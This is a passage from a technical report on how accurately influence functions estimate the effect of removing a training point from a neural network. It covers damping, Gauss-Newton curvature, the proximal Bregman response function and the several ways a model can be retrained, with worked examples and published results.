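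According to *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021), when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on separable data, the parameters diverge but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. An adaptive optimiser such as Adam can lead to a different direction.

Near interpolation, squared loss has vanishing gradients but each point's curvature stays the same, while with logistic loss both approach zero. A point's margin m is its score, signed so that it is positive when the network classifies the point correctly. The slope of the point's logistic loss has size 1/(1 + eᵐ). For large m, the slope and the curvature are both close to e⁻ᵐ, which is about 0.000045 at m = 10. The influence estimate divides the slope by the curvature, so it can stay at an ordinary size while both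 go to zero.

Suppose we fit one parameter θ by logistic regression, without a penalty, to two identical points with x = 1 and label 1. Training starts at θ = 0 and stops at θ = 10. For removing one point, the influence estimate is −0.000045/0.000091, or −0.5, and the Newton formula gives −1. But the full gradient isn't zero at θ = 10, so an actual Newton step, which uses the gradient of the retained loss, moves θ up by 1. If we retrain on one point for the same length of time with very small gradient steps, θ reaches 9.31, a change of −0.69. If we train for longer, θ passes 10 and keeps growing.

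The leave-one-out effect in this example therefore depends on when training stops, which the influence formula does not account for. It also depends on the step sizes. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that for linear models with the closely related exponential loss, increasingly large steps can compensate for the rapidly vanishing gradients and speed up convergence to the maximum margin. Two runs with the same data and number of steps but different step sizes can thus end with parameters that are far apart.

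A penalty restores a finite minimum. Using the two feature vectors from the ridge example with label 1 for both points and logistic loss, we get these changes in the score of point 1 when it is removed:

| Penalty λ | Score before removal | Influence estimate | Newton step | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.24 | −0.70 | −2.31 | −2.29 |
| 0.0001 | 8.20 | −0.81 | −4.31 | −4.28 |

As the penalty weakens, the influence estimate falls from 31 to 19 per cent of the actual effect. It doesn't fall to zero as it did with squared loss, because the curvature shrinks along with the gradient. The Newton step is no longer exact, but it is within about 1 per cent of the actual effect at both penalty strengths.

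The Newton step works well here partly because removing point 1 lowers the other point's score by less than 0.4. For a point that the model classifies confidently, changing the score by one unit multiplies or divides the curvature by about 2.7. A removal that moved many other scores by several units would violate premise 3 badly.

### Influence as sensitivity to targets

When a network fits its training data almost exactly, the influence estimate shrinks because the training residual is one of its factors. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) proves this for a wide class of models and studies what remains when the residual is removed.

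Let ŷᵢ be the model's prediction for some example i. The target-response Jacobian J is a table whose entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which ŷᵢ changes when the target yⱼ of training point j changes. To derive it for squared loss, differentiate the condition that the full gradient is zero with respect to yⱼ. This gives a parameter movement of H⁻¹∇f(xⱼ) per unit change in the target, and multiplying by the gradient of prediction i gives

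Jᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹∇f(xⱼ).

The influence estimate uses gⱼ = (ŷⱼ − yⱼ)∇f(xⱼ) in place of ∇f(xⱼ), so the predicted change in ŷᵢ from removing point j is Jᵢⱼ(ŷⱼ − yⱼ). Geertsema and Geertsema define influence as the effect of adding weight, which reverses the sign. To first order, removing a point has the same effect as changing its target to the model's prediction. If the model already fits the target exactly, the target doesn't change and the estimate is zero. In the ridge example with λ = 0.01, J₁₁ is 0.993 and the residual factor is −0.0033, so the influence estimate is about −0.0033.

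The identity is exact at any stationary point with an invertible Hessian, even one that is not a minimum. The loss must depend on one output and one target. For squared, logistic and Poisson losses, the extra factor is the residual. Other losses have a different factor, and cross-entropy with several classes needs one residual per class. The identity also holds when both quantities use the same approximation to the Hessian.

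Researchers sometimes use influence to decide which labels to change. Geertsema and Geertsema cite a study that ranked training points by their influence on a fairness measure and then flipped the labels of the highest-ranked points. The identity predicts that influence will fail as a substitute for J in three ways:

- Small residuals shrink the predicted changes towards zero, even if the predictions would respond strongly to a new target. They call this interpolation collapse.
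- Residuals with mixed signs scramble the direction of the predicted changes (direction washout). If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the residuals, weighted by Jᵢⱼ², then for random changes to single targets the correlation between the two predictions is μ/√(μ² + σ²).
- With several classes, influence gives the same answer whichever class a label moves to, and that answer shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the recorded label (true-class collapse).

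The experiments tested both quantities on small tanh networks with one hidden layer. Each network was trained to a stationary point. After a single target was changed, training continued from the fitted parameters. R² measures how well the predicted changes in output matched the actual changes, and is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average change.

| Dataset | Training points | Parameters | R² for J | R² for influence |
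|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman #1 (simulated regression) | 2,000 | 769 | 0.998 | −0.42 |
| MAGIC (telescope signals) | 14,265 | 769 | 1.000 | −0.20 |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 1,000,000 | 3,841 | 0.991 | −0.21 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2,000 | about 41,000 | 0.92 | −0.20 |

On the first three datasets, the influence predictions had almost no correlation with the actual changes, as direction washout implies. On MNIST, their spread was a tenth of the actual spread and the correlation was −0.37. Another test, on Californian house prices, examined how predictions would change if the values recorded at the upper limit of the data were 5 to 50 per cent higher. The R² was 0.98 to 1.00 for J and 0.21 to 0.27 for influence.

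These results don't show that influence fails at its original task. Geertsema and Geertsema stress that it correctly measures how predictions respond to small changes in the weight of a training point, and their experiments changed targets without deleting any points. The tests also provide little evidence about networks that fit their training data exactly, because only the MNIST network has more parameters than training points, every network has a penalty, and the MNIST network typically gives the recorded class a probability of about 0.92.

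The identity still helps to explain what goes wrong with deletion near interpolation. For a linear model with squared loss, the exact effect of removing point j on prediction i is

Jᵢⱼ(ŷⱼ − yⱼ) / (1 − hⱼ).

Geertsema and Geertsema trace the ordinary least squares version of this formula to a 1982 book by Cook and Weisberg. Dividing by 1 − hⱼ turns the training residual into the leave-one-out residual. So for deletion, J needs a residual as a factor, and the one in the influence estimate is too small. Direction washout is not a problem here because the sign of a deleted point's residual determines which way the predictions move.

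### Wide networks that behave like linear models

The exact formulas for squared loss apply to models that are linear in their parameters. A network can come close to this if training barely moves its parameters from their initial values θ₀. Its output is then approximately

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

which is linear in θ, with the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) as a fixed feature vector. The inner products of these vectors form the neural tangent kernel. Bachmann and colleagues review results showing that very wide networks trained with small learning rates evolve almost exactly like this linear model. The formulas from the two-point example then apply, with the neural tangent kernel as K.

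Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, use this idea to predict the effect of removing a point. They consider networks with two layers and ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero). Their main theorem assumes that:

1. training changes only the first layer and follows the gradient in infinitely small steps;
2. the loss is squared error plus a penalty on the distance from the initial parameters, with strength λ between 0 and √n;
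3. the initial weights are small and random, the inputs have length 1, and the outputs stay bounded;
4. the hidden layer is sufficiently wide.

Under these conditions, the network's true leave-one-out effect on the test loss is, with high probability, as close as desired to the exact leave-one-out effect of the corresponding kernel model. The error from replacing the network with the kernel model therefore vanishes with width, but the theorem doesn't show that the influence estimate becomes accurate.

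Zhang and Zhang in fact prove a lower bound on the influence estimate's error. In the infinitely wide limit, the influence estimate contains the point's training residual, while the main term of the true effect contains its leave-one-out residual. Apart from a second-order term that is usually small, the relative error is at least

λ_min / (λ_min + λ),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training points. In the two-point example λ_min is 1, so at λ = 0.01 the bound is 99.0 per cent, and the actual error is 99.3 per cent. Greater width doesn't remove this error, but a stronger penalty reduces it. They also show that the error tends to be smaller for points in dense regions of the data. This fits the leverage explanation, since similar points share the curvature in the directions that matter.

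The experiments used networks trained to distinguish two classes of images, with 5,000 training images from MNIST or from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The networks were retrained without each of the 40 most influential images, one at a time, and the results were compared with the kernel predictions. With 10,000 hidden units, the Pearson correlation was 0.977 on MNIST and 0.968 on CIFAR-10. With 80,000 units, it was 0.996 on both. The larger MNIST network has about 63 million trained parameters, so it is heavily overparameterised. But these correlations don't measure errors in the size of the predicted effects, and the test leaves out images with small effects.

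The theorem requires a far greater width, which grows at least as fast as n¹⁰ when the other quantities stay fixed. For 5,000 training points and λ = 1, this is about 10³⁷ hidden units, ignoring constants. The experiments suggest that much smaller networks can behave like the kernel model, but the theorem gives no guarantee for any network that someone could build for a dataset of that size.

Working with a Hessian for p parameters takes a lot of computation when p is much larger than n, the number of training points. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) describes a smaller calculation, called the dual representation. In a linearised model with a penalty on the distance from θ₀, the trained parameters equal θ₀ plus a weighted sum of the training points' gradient vectors. Retraining without some points changes only the weights in this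 sum, so one can solve for at most n weights per output instead of p parameters.

In the two-point example with λ = 1, each point has a weight of ¼. When we remove point 1, its weight becomes 0 and the weight of point 2 rises to ⅓. A removed point always has zero weight after retraining, so only the weights of the retained points are unknown, and removing more points leaves fewer weights to solve for.

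Sun and Valaee call their estimate an influence function, but it uses the Hessian of the loss on the retained data, so it is the Newton step in this report's terms. They note that the Hessian on the full data can be used instead when only a small fraction of the data is removed. The examples above show that a small fraction isn't enough when leverages are high. The dual representation is equivalent to the original problem when the loss is convex in the model's output, the penalty is positive, and the gradient vectors of the training points are linearly independent. The last condition requires at least as many parameters as training points times outputs, so it suits overparameterised models.

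On linearised networks, the dual method was generally faster than the usual calculation and about as accurate, even when Sun and Valaee removed up to 90 per cent of the data. It also works for infinitely wide networks, which have no finite Hessian. When Sun and Valaee removed half the training data for two such networks, the estimated changes at ten test points were accurate. The method must store a matrix with one row and one column for every combination of training point and output. For MNIST's 60,000 training images and ten classes, that is 360 billion entries.

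Whether these results extend to ordinary trained networks depends on how far training moves the parameters. A network learns features when its gradient vectors ∇f(x) change during training, and the linear approximation assumes that they don't. Sun and Valaee tested this by training an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units to tell handwritten 3s from 8s. With a strong penalty on the distance from θ₀, the network stayed close to its linear approximation and the estimates matched retraining well. As they weakened the penalty, test accuracy improved, but the network left the linear regime and both the dual and the original estimates became unreliable.

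These results assume a penalty that pulls parameters towards their initial values, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero. A network that learns features therefore generally fails the conditions, even if it is very wide. One exception is a network in which only the last layer trains, because its output is exactly linear in the trained parameters. The Newton step is then exact with squared loss and a positive penalty. Sun and Valaee suggest that fine-tuning a pretrained network might also meet the conditions, because the parameters may stay close to their starting values, but they didn't test this.

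## Flat and negative curvature, and what damping changes

The exact formulas for linear models don't apply to a network that learns features. For such a network, the influence estimate depends on the Hessian at the parameters where training stopped, and premise 1 requires the loss to curve upwards there in every direction.

Each eigenvalue of H measures this curvature along its eigenvector. When the parameters move a small distance along the eigenvector, the gradient changes along the same direction at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. If the removed point's gradient has component c along an eigenvector with eigenvalue q, the influence estimate moves the parameters by c/q along it, so for a given c, the movement is larger when q is closer to zero.

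### Measured curvature of trained networks

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has 10¹² entries, so researchers estimate its eigenvalues without forming it. *WinQ* (2026), a paper on training language models with low-precision weights, describes a common method called stochastic Lanczos quadrature. The method repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian and uses the results to build a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of the Hessian.

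According to *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026), overparameterised networks have a large cluster of eigenvalues that are numerically indistinguishable from zero and only a handful that are larger. The paper counts an eigenvalue as negative only if its magnitude exceeds 0.1 per cent of the largest, because estimates inside the cluster are too imprecise to give a reliable sign. The inverse Hessian gives this cluster the most weight, so the influence estimate depends most on the eigenvalues that are hardest to measure.

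*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates very large negative eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. The estimate used only ten Lanczos steps and short passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The paper describes the result as only indicative because the details of the model's training data were not known. The loss in this estimate is also measured on WikiText-2, and a model can be at a minimum of its training loss without being at a minimum of its WikiText-2 loss.

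Flat and negative directions cause different problems. Along an exactly flat direction, the curvature q is zero, so c/q is undefined. Along a nearly flat direction, c/q can be very large. If q = 0.001, a gradient component c of 0.01 moves the parameters by 10. A quadratic approximation made at θ̂ is unlikely to hold that far away, and dividing by q also multiplies any error in the gradient component by 1,000.

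A negative eigenvalue means θ̂ isn't a minimum. Removing the point leaves a gradient of −c along the eigenvector, so the retained loss falls as the parameters move in the direction of c. With q negative, the formula moves them the opposite way, because a Newton step goes to the point where the quadratic's gradient is zero, which is a maximum along this direction.

Negative curvature also disrupts the iterative methods used in place of an explicit inverse. Conjugate gradients, a standard method for solving large linear systems, requires a positive definite matrix. In tests on a vision-language model, *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) found that this solver repeatedly encountered negative curvature and stopped early. The influence estimates changed as the iteration limit rose from 10 to 40 to 160, so they depended on the solver's path rather than a stable inverse.

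### Damping

The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H⁻¹gᵢ with (H + ρI)⁻¹gᵢ for some positive number ρ. This adds ρ to every eigenvalue. With ρ = 0.1, the multiplier that the inverse applies to each gradient component changes as follows:

| Eigenvalue | Multiplier without damping | Multiplier with damping 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| −0.01 | −100 | 11.1 |

Damping barely affects the steep direction, but it removes 99 per cent of the movement along the nearly flat one. The multiplier for the negative direction changes sign and becomes the largest of the three. The estimate now moves downhill in that direction, but not by the distance to a minimum, because the quadratic has no minimum there. The distance is also sensitive to ρ, and the third multiplier would be 1,000 with ρ = 0.011 and −200 with ρ = 0.005. Damping therefore has to be well above the size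 of the most negative eigenvalue, and damping that large suppresses all the directions with small positive curvature.

Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty of ½ρ‖θ − θ̂‖² when calculating the effect of a deletion. Unlike the penalties in earlier sections, this one is not used in training or retraining. Along a direction with positive eigenvalue q, the damped estimate is q/(q + ρ) times the undamped one. If the undamped estimate was correct, the damped one is too small by a factor that differs between directions, so damping can change the ranking of training points as well as the size of their estimated effects.

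Papers often state damping for the average loss. A value of 0.001 with 6,000 training points corresponds to ρ = 6 for the summed loss.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix and EK-FAC

Another remedy is to drop the part of the Hessian that can produce negative eigenvalues. With squared loss, as shown earlier, point i has Hessian ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + sᵢ∇²f(xᵢ). Only the second term can have negative eigenvalues, because the residuals sᵢ and the network's second derivatives can have either sign. Dropping that term and summing the first over all training points gives the Gauss-Newton matrix G. For other losses, G also includes the second derivative of each loss with respect to the network's outputs, and it has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in those outputs, as squared loss and cross-entropy are.

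A network with parameters a and b and output ab shows the difference. Suppose the target is 1 and training has reached a = b = 1.1, so the output is 1.21. The Hessian has eigenvalues 2.63 and −0.21, while G has eigenvalues 2.42 and 0. Using G therefore replaces the negative curvature with zero curvature, which still needs damping. At an exact fit the two matrices are equal because the residuals are zero.

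*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton matrix as standard practice, and Grosse and colleagues used it for their language models. But G is as large as H, so large networks need a further approximation. The best known is EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, which one computes in three steps:

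1. Treat each layer separately and ignore the curvature between layers.
2. Approximate each layer's block by two small matrices. For one example, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. One averages the products of inputs with each other, averages the products of output gradients with each other, and combines the two results as if they were independent.
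3. Keep the eigenvectors of this approximation, but replace each eigenvalue with the average squared size of the gradients along its eigenvector.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block has 10¹² entries, while the two small matrices have two million in total.

It's unclear how much these approximations harm the estimates. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) notes that influence functions may tolerate some errors in the curvature and be very sensitive to others. In *Under the Influence* (2026), a comparison of methods for language models, the third step didn't clearly improve attribution, and the experiments left it out. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) derives an error bound for EK-FAC that depends only on its eigenvalues. But the derivation uses the same eigenvectors for G and its approximation, so the bound omits any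 error in them.

### Fragile estimates in larger networks

Until 2020, the best evidence that influence estimates worked for neural networks came from Koh and Liang's small convolutional network. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether the result extended to larger networks.

They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because the networks were small enough to compute the exact Hessian. After training each network for 60,000 steps, they removed one training point at a time and continued training for 7,500 steps from the trained parameters. For the most influential sixth of the training points, they then compared the actual and predicted changes in loss on the test point with the highest loss.

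For a network with one hidden layer of five units and weight decay (a training penalty on squared parameter values), the Spearman correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular and needed damping. With damping of 0.001, the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse.

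Next came image classifiers of increasing size, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each one, Basu and colleagues removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time and retrained from the trained parameters for 6 per cent of the original number of steps. These are the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
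|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the correlations fall steadily from the small network (2,600 parameters) to ResNet50 (tens of millions). The CIFAR-10 results are less consistent, and three of the five networks had higher correlations without weight decay, although it had helped on Iris and MNIST. A correlation over 40 points has a sampling error of roughly 0.16, so small differences between rows could be due to chance.

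The choice of training images mattered too. For the small convolutional network with weight decay, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images when Basu and colleagues used the most influential training images, and it fell considerably when they used those from the 30th percentile of influence scores. Koh and Liang had tested only highly influential training images on this kind of network.

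On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for a ResNet50 on both test images they tried. But the comparison was unreliable, because when they trained the original model for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Much of the supposed effect of a deletion could therefore have come from the extra training.

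Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, questioned how researchers had measured these failures. They ran the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue did grow with both, as Basu and colleagues had found, so Epifano and colleagues rejected the suggestion that higher curvature explains worse estimates.

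Unlike in the earlier Iris experiment, however, Epifano and colleagues computed influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, cross-entropy is convex in the last layer's parameters, so depth should matter much less. Their result therefore doesn't refute the earlier finding about whole networks.

For larger models, they trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten repeats. The correlation was significant only for the small network on MNIST, and it dropped sharply as the number of parameters grew. Both papers report poor measured correlations in large networks, but they differ on whether the influence estimates or the tests are to blame.

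Epifano and colleagues criticise the tests' use of Spearman correlation and the way they retrain the model. They show two cases with a correlation of about 0.85. The estimates follow the true changes apart from scale in one case and deviate substantially in the other. They also tracked the test loss during retraining. It settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which they take as a sign that the model had left its original minimum. They conclude that faulty tests provide no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. Such tests can't show that the estimates are accurate either.

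### What the damped estimate approximates

Bae and colleagues had taken a different approach in 2022. They worked out what the damped influence estimate does approximate, and split the gap between it and retraining from scratch into five parts. Each part is the difference made by one change to the procedure:

| Part of the gap | What changes |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained parameters instead of the original initial values |
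| Proximity gap | The damping penalty keeps the parameters near their trained values |
| Non-convergence gap | A penalty on changes in the model's predictions replaces the training loss |
| Linearisation error | Local approximations replace the network's outputs and the loss |
| Solver error | An iterative method solves the linear system only approximately |

The warm-start gap arises because an overparameterised network has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on where training starts. The non-convergence gap is large when training stopped early. Retraining such a network mostly shows the effect of training for longer, as in the ImageNet test. Bae and colleagues regard this as a nuisance, because users of influence functions want to know the effect of deleting the point.

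They combine the first three changes in the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the parameters where training stopped, whether or not it had converged, and let ε again be the share of its weight that point i has lost. For the summed loss, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

Σⱼ Dⱼ(f(xⱼ; θ), f(xⱼ; θˢ)) − εℓᵢ(θ) + ½ρ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. Each Dⱼ is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which a convex function lies above its tangent line:

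Dⱼ(u, v) = ℓⱼ(u) − ℓⱼ(v) − ℓⱼ′(v)(u − v)

Here ℓⱼ is the loss on point j as a function of the model's output. For squared loss, D is ½(u − v)². For squared loss and cross-entropy, the first term amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the original labels. The second term raises the loss on the removed point, and the third is the damping penalty.

As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the two penalties are never negative, and both are zero at θˢ. θˢ is therefore a minimum at ε = 0, even if training hadn't converged. Repeating the derivation of the influence estimate for this objective gives (G + ρI)⁻¹gᵢ. The part of the Hessian that contains the network's second derivatives drops out because the new and old predictions are equal at θˢ. Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix are therefore exact parts of the derivative for the PBRF, as *Steering by Influence*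 points out.

The PBRF satisfies premise 1 by changing the target of the prediction. For a linear model with squared loss, we can compute what the change costs. At ε = 1 the squared terms for the removed point cancel, and the PBRF moves the parameters by (G − Gᵢ + ρI)⁻¹gᵢ, where Gᵢ is point i's share of G. This is a Newton step with damping. In the three-point regression with (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 5), removing the third point changes the slope as follows:

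| Damping ρ | Influence estimate | PBRF | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.333 | −1.000 | −1 |
| 10 | −0.125 | −0.167 | −1 |
| 100 | −0.0189 | −0.0196 | −1 |

With ρ = 100, the influence estimate is within 4 per cent of the PBRF but captures only 2 per cent of the true effect. Damping lowers the point's leverage, which brings the estimate closer to the PBRF. It also keeps both close to the trained parameters, whereas retraining moves the parameters further away.

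The experiments on networks show the same combination. Bae and colleagues repeated training with a different random example deleted each time. For logistic regression, the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.999. For a multilayer perceptron it was 0.032 against retraining, but 0.974 against the PBRF. They compared five networks on a tenth of MNIST, and their Pearson and Spearman correlations with the influence estimate were:

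| Network | PBRF | Retraining from θˢ | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

With about 20 deletions per network, the individual correlations with retraining are imprecise, and random variation between training runs lowers them. But the contrast with the PBRF column is too large and consistent to be chance. For LeNet, the Spearman correlation with the PBRF is only 0.52, so a high Pearson correlation probably reflects a few points with large effects.

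Bae and colleagues also measured each part of the gap directly, as the average distance between two models' outputs on the training data. Their tests included image classifiers, an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) and a small transformer language model. The first three parts dominated in every test, and for most networks the last two were at least ten times smaller. In the transformer, which they trained for only ten epochs, non-convergence contributed most.

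When Bae and colleagues increased damping, the linearisation and solver errors fell but the proximity gap grew, as in the three-point example. More weight decay during training reduced all five parts. Koh and Liang had reported that one iterative solver gave more accurate estimates than another, and Bae and colleagues traced this difference to the software, which used different damping for the two.

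Agreement with the PBRF supports the claim that the influence estimate predicts how the model would change if someone raised the loss on one training point while holding the other predictions and the parameters roughly fixed. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples and for constructing data-poisoning attacks, since none of these tasks requires the exact result of retraining.

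An accurate estimate of the PBRF isn't enough for machine unlearning, where the goal is the model that training without the data would have produced. Nor does it support a claim that a language model would have lacked some behaviour if a particular document had been missing. Grosse and colleagues tested whether their approximations computed the intended quantity by checking their estimates against the PBRF, but the PBRF can be far from the leave-one-out effect.

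### Sampling nearby models instead of inverting the Hessian

One recent response avoids the inverse altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single trained model with a probability distribution over models near it:

probability of θ ∝ exp(−L(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θ̂‖²)

The first term favours models that fit the training data, and the second favours models close to the trained one. When point i loses a little weight, models that fit it badly become more probable. The average of an output f over the distribution then changes at a rate equal to the covariance of f(θ) and ℓᵢ(θ). Kreer and colleagues call this the local Bayesian influence function. (They define influence as the effect of adding weight, so their version has a minus sign.)

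To estimate the covariance, one takes noisy gradient steps around the trained model, records both losses at each step, and computes how they vary together. Flat directions cause no division by zero, because the samples spread out along them until the second term limits the spread. The method can also capture effects of third and higher derivatives of the loss.

However, it stays close to the damped influence estimate. If the loss is approximately quadratic and the outputs approximately linear, the covariance equals ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹gᵢ. The localisation strength γ acts as damping, and choosing it changes the quantity being estimated, just as choosing the damping does. The method also gives only the initial rate of change as a point loses weight, so it has the same error from premise 2. In the three-point regression with γ = 0, the covariance for removing the third point is −1/3, the same as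 the influence estimate, while the true change is −1.

Kreer and colleagues tested the Bayesian method on a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters and up to 47,500 training images from CIFAR-10. They trained 100 models on random subsets of 10 to 70 per cent of the available points and measured the LDS. The Bayesian method and EK-FAC had similar scores, but the Bayesian method did slightly better on small datasets and EK-FAC did slightly better on large ones. Both did better than TRAK and gradient similarity, which multiplies two loss gradients together and ignores curvature.

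These results are limited evidence about single deletions because each test removed at least 30 per cent of the data. Also, the model used for attribution trained for eight epochs, but the retrained models trained for only one. When Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds, the scores varied substantially between seeds, though the methods largely agreed on each seed. They say either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

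The method did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, on Wikipedia text. The LDS was 0.110 for the Bayesian method, 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity, with standard deviations of about 0.11 to 0.13. The Bayesian score was the best they found after a wide search over sampling settings, and they attribute the gap to sampling difficulties. EK-FAC's small lead over gradient similarity suggests that correcting for curvature added little in this test.

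### Certifying scores despite flat directions

A December 2025 preprint by Li and colleagues treats flat directions as a problem for robustness guarantees. Their stability certificates for TRAK scores, described earlier, depend on a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast a score can change as the training data shift. The Newton-step theorems use a different Lipschitz condition, which applies to the Hessian.

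A TRAK score has the form φ(x)ᵀQ⁻¹φ(xᵢ), where φ is a vector of gradients for an example and Q is the average of φφᵀ over the training data, plus a little damping. Small eigenvalues of Q have the same effect as small eigenvalues of H. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue was about 271,000 times the smallest, so a shift along the flattest direction could change a score far more than an equal shift along the steepest one. With Euclidean distance, the Lipschitz constant was about 77 million, and the resulting intervals were too wide for Li and colleagues to certify the order of any pair of training points.

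They propose measuring the distance between two examples as

√[(φ(x) − φ(x′))ᵀQ⁻¹(φ(x) − φ(x′))],

which scales each direction by how much the training data vary along it. A small shift along a flat direction then counts as a large one. The Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of 76, to about one million, which is how they certify 68.7 per cent of pairs.

The two certification rates aren't directly comparable, because a given radius allows different shifts under the two distances. The new metric limits movement along the directions where the scores are most fragile, so the certificate is informative if realistic changes to the data stay within that limit. Li and colleagues also avoided most of the difficulties of deep networks by training only the last layer, which made the loss convex. With 5,130 parameters and 50,000 images, the model was not overparameterised.

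Li and colleagues' removal tests gave mixed results. For a two-layer network on MNIST, removing the highest-ranked points raised the test loss 2.1 times as fast as removing random points. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images, removing the highest-ranked points didn't consistently lower accuracy. They suggest that many of these points were outliers, ambiguous images or labelling errors.

Finding labelling errors worked much better. Li and colleagues gave 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and ranked all the images by φ(xᵢ)ᵀQ⁻¹φ(xᵢ), a form of leverage. The top fifth of the ranking contained 94.1 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with the 20 per cent expected from a random fifth. Someone checking labels can use this ranking without knowing how removing each image would change the model.

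## Which retrained model the estimate refers to

Premise 4 is that retraining without the point would reach the minimum near the trained parameters. This is a safe assumption for a convex loss with a penalty, but a large network has many minima, and training often stops before reaching any of them. "The retrained model" can then refer to several models, and the influence estimate may be accurate for one but not for another.

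### Four kinds of retraining

A training run depends on random choices, mainly the initial parameters and the order in which the optimiser sees the data. Programs generate these choices from a number called the seed. At least four procedures could count as removing point i:

1. Nearest minimum: start at the trained parameters and move to the closest minimum of the retained loss.
2. Continued training: drop the point and run the optimiser for more steps from the trained parameters.
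3. Same-seed retraining: start again from the original initial parameters and use the same batches in the same order, but leave out the point's loss.
4. Average over seeds: train many models with the point and many without it, and compare the average outputs.

The influence estimate is derived for the nearest minimum. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, prove that if the Hessian is invertible, a nearby stationary point exists after a slight change to a training point's weight, even if the loss isn't convex. They add that retraining isn't guaranteed to end there.

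The answers can be far apart in the earlier example, where the feature vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and both targets are 1. Without a penalty, gradient descent fits both points exactly from any initial parameters θ₀ = (a, b, c), so the model always predicts 1 for point 1. If it trains on point 2 alone, it predicts ½ + a + b/2 − c/2 for point 1.

| Kind of retraining | Change in the prediction for point 1 |
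|---|---|
| Nearest minimum | 0 |
| Continued training | 0 |
| Same seed, θ₀ = (0.3, 0, 0) | −0.2 |
| Same seed, θ₀ = (−0.3, 0, 0) | −0.8 |
| Average over seeds, if initial parameters average zero | −0.5 |

When the network fits the training data exactly, the influence estimate is zero for any positive damping. That is exactly right if the retrained model is the nearest minimum of the loss without the removed point, or if it comes from continuing training without that point, but it is wrong if the model is retrained from the start.

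The nearest minimum and continued training give the same retrained model here only because the original training had converged. If it had stopped early, one could separate the effect of deleting the point from the effect of extra training by continuing training twice, once with the point and once without it, and comparing the results.

### How seed noise hides a deletion

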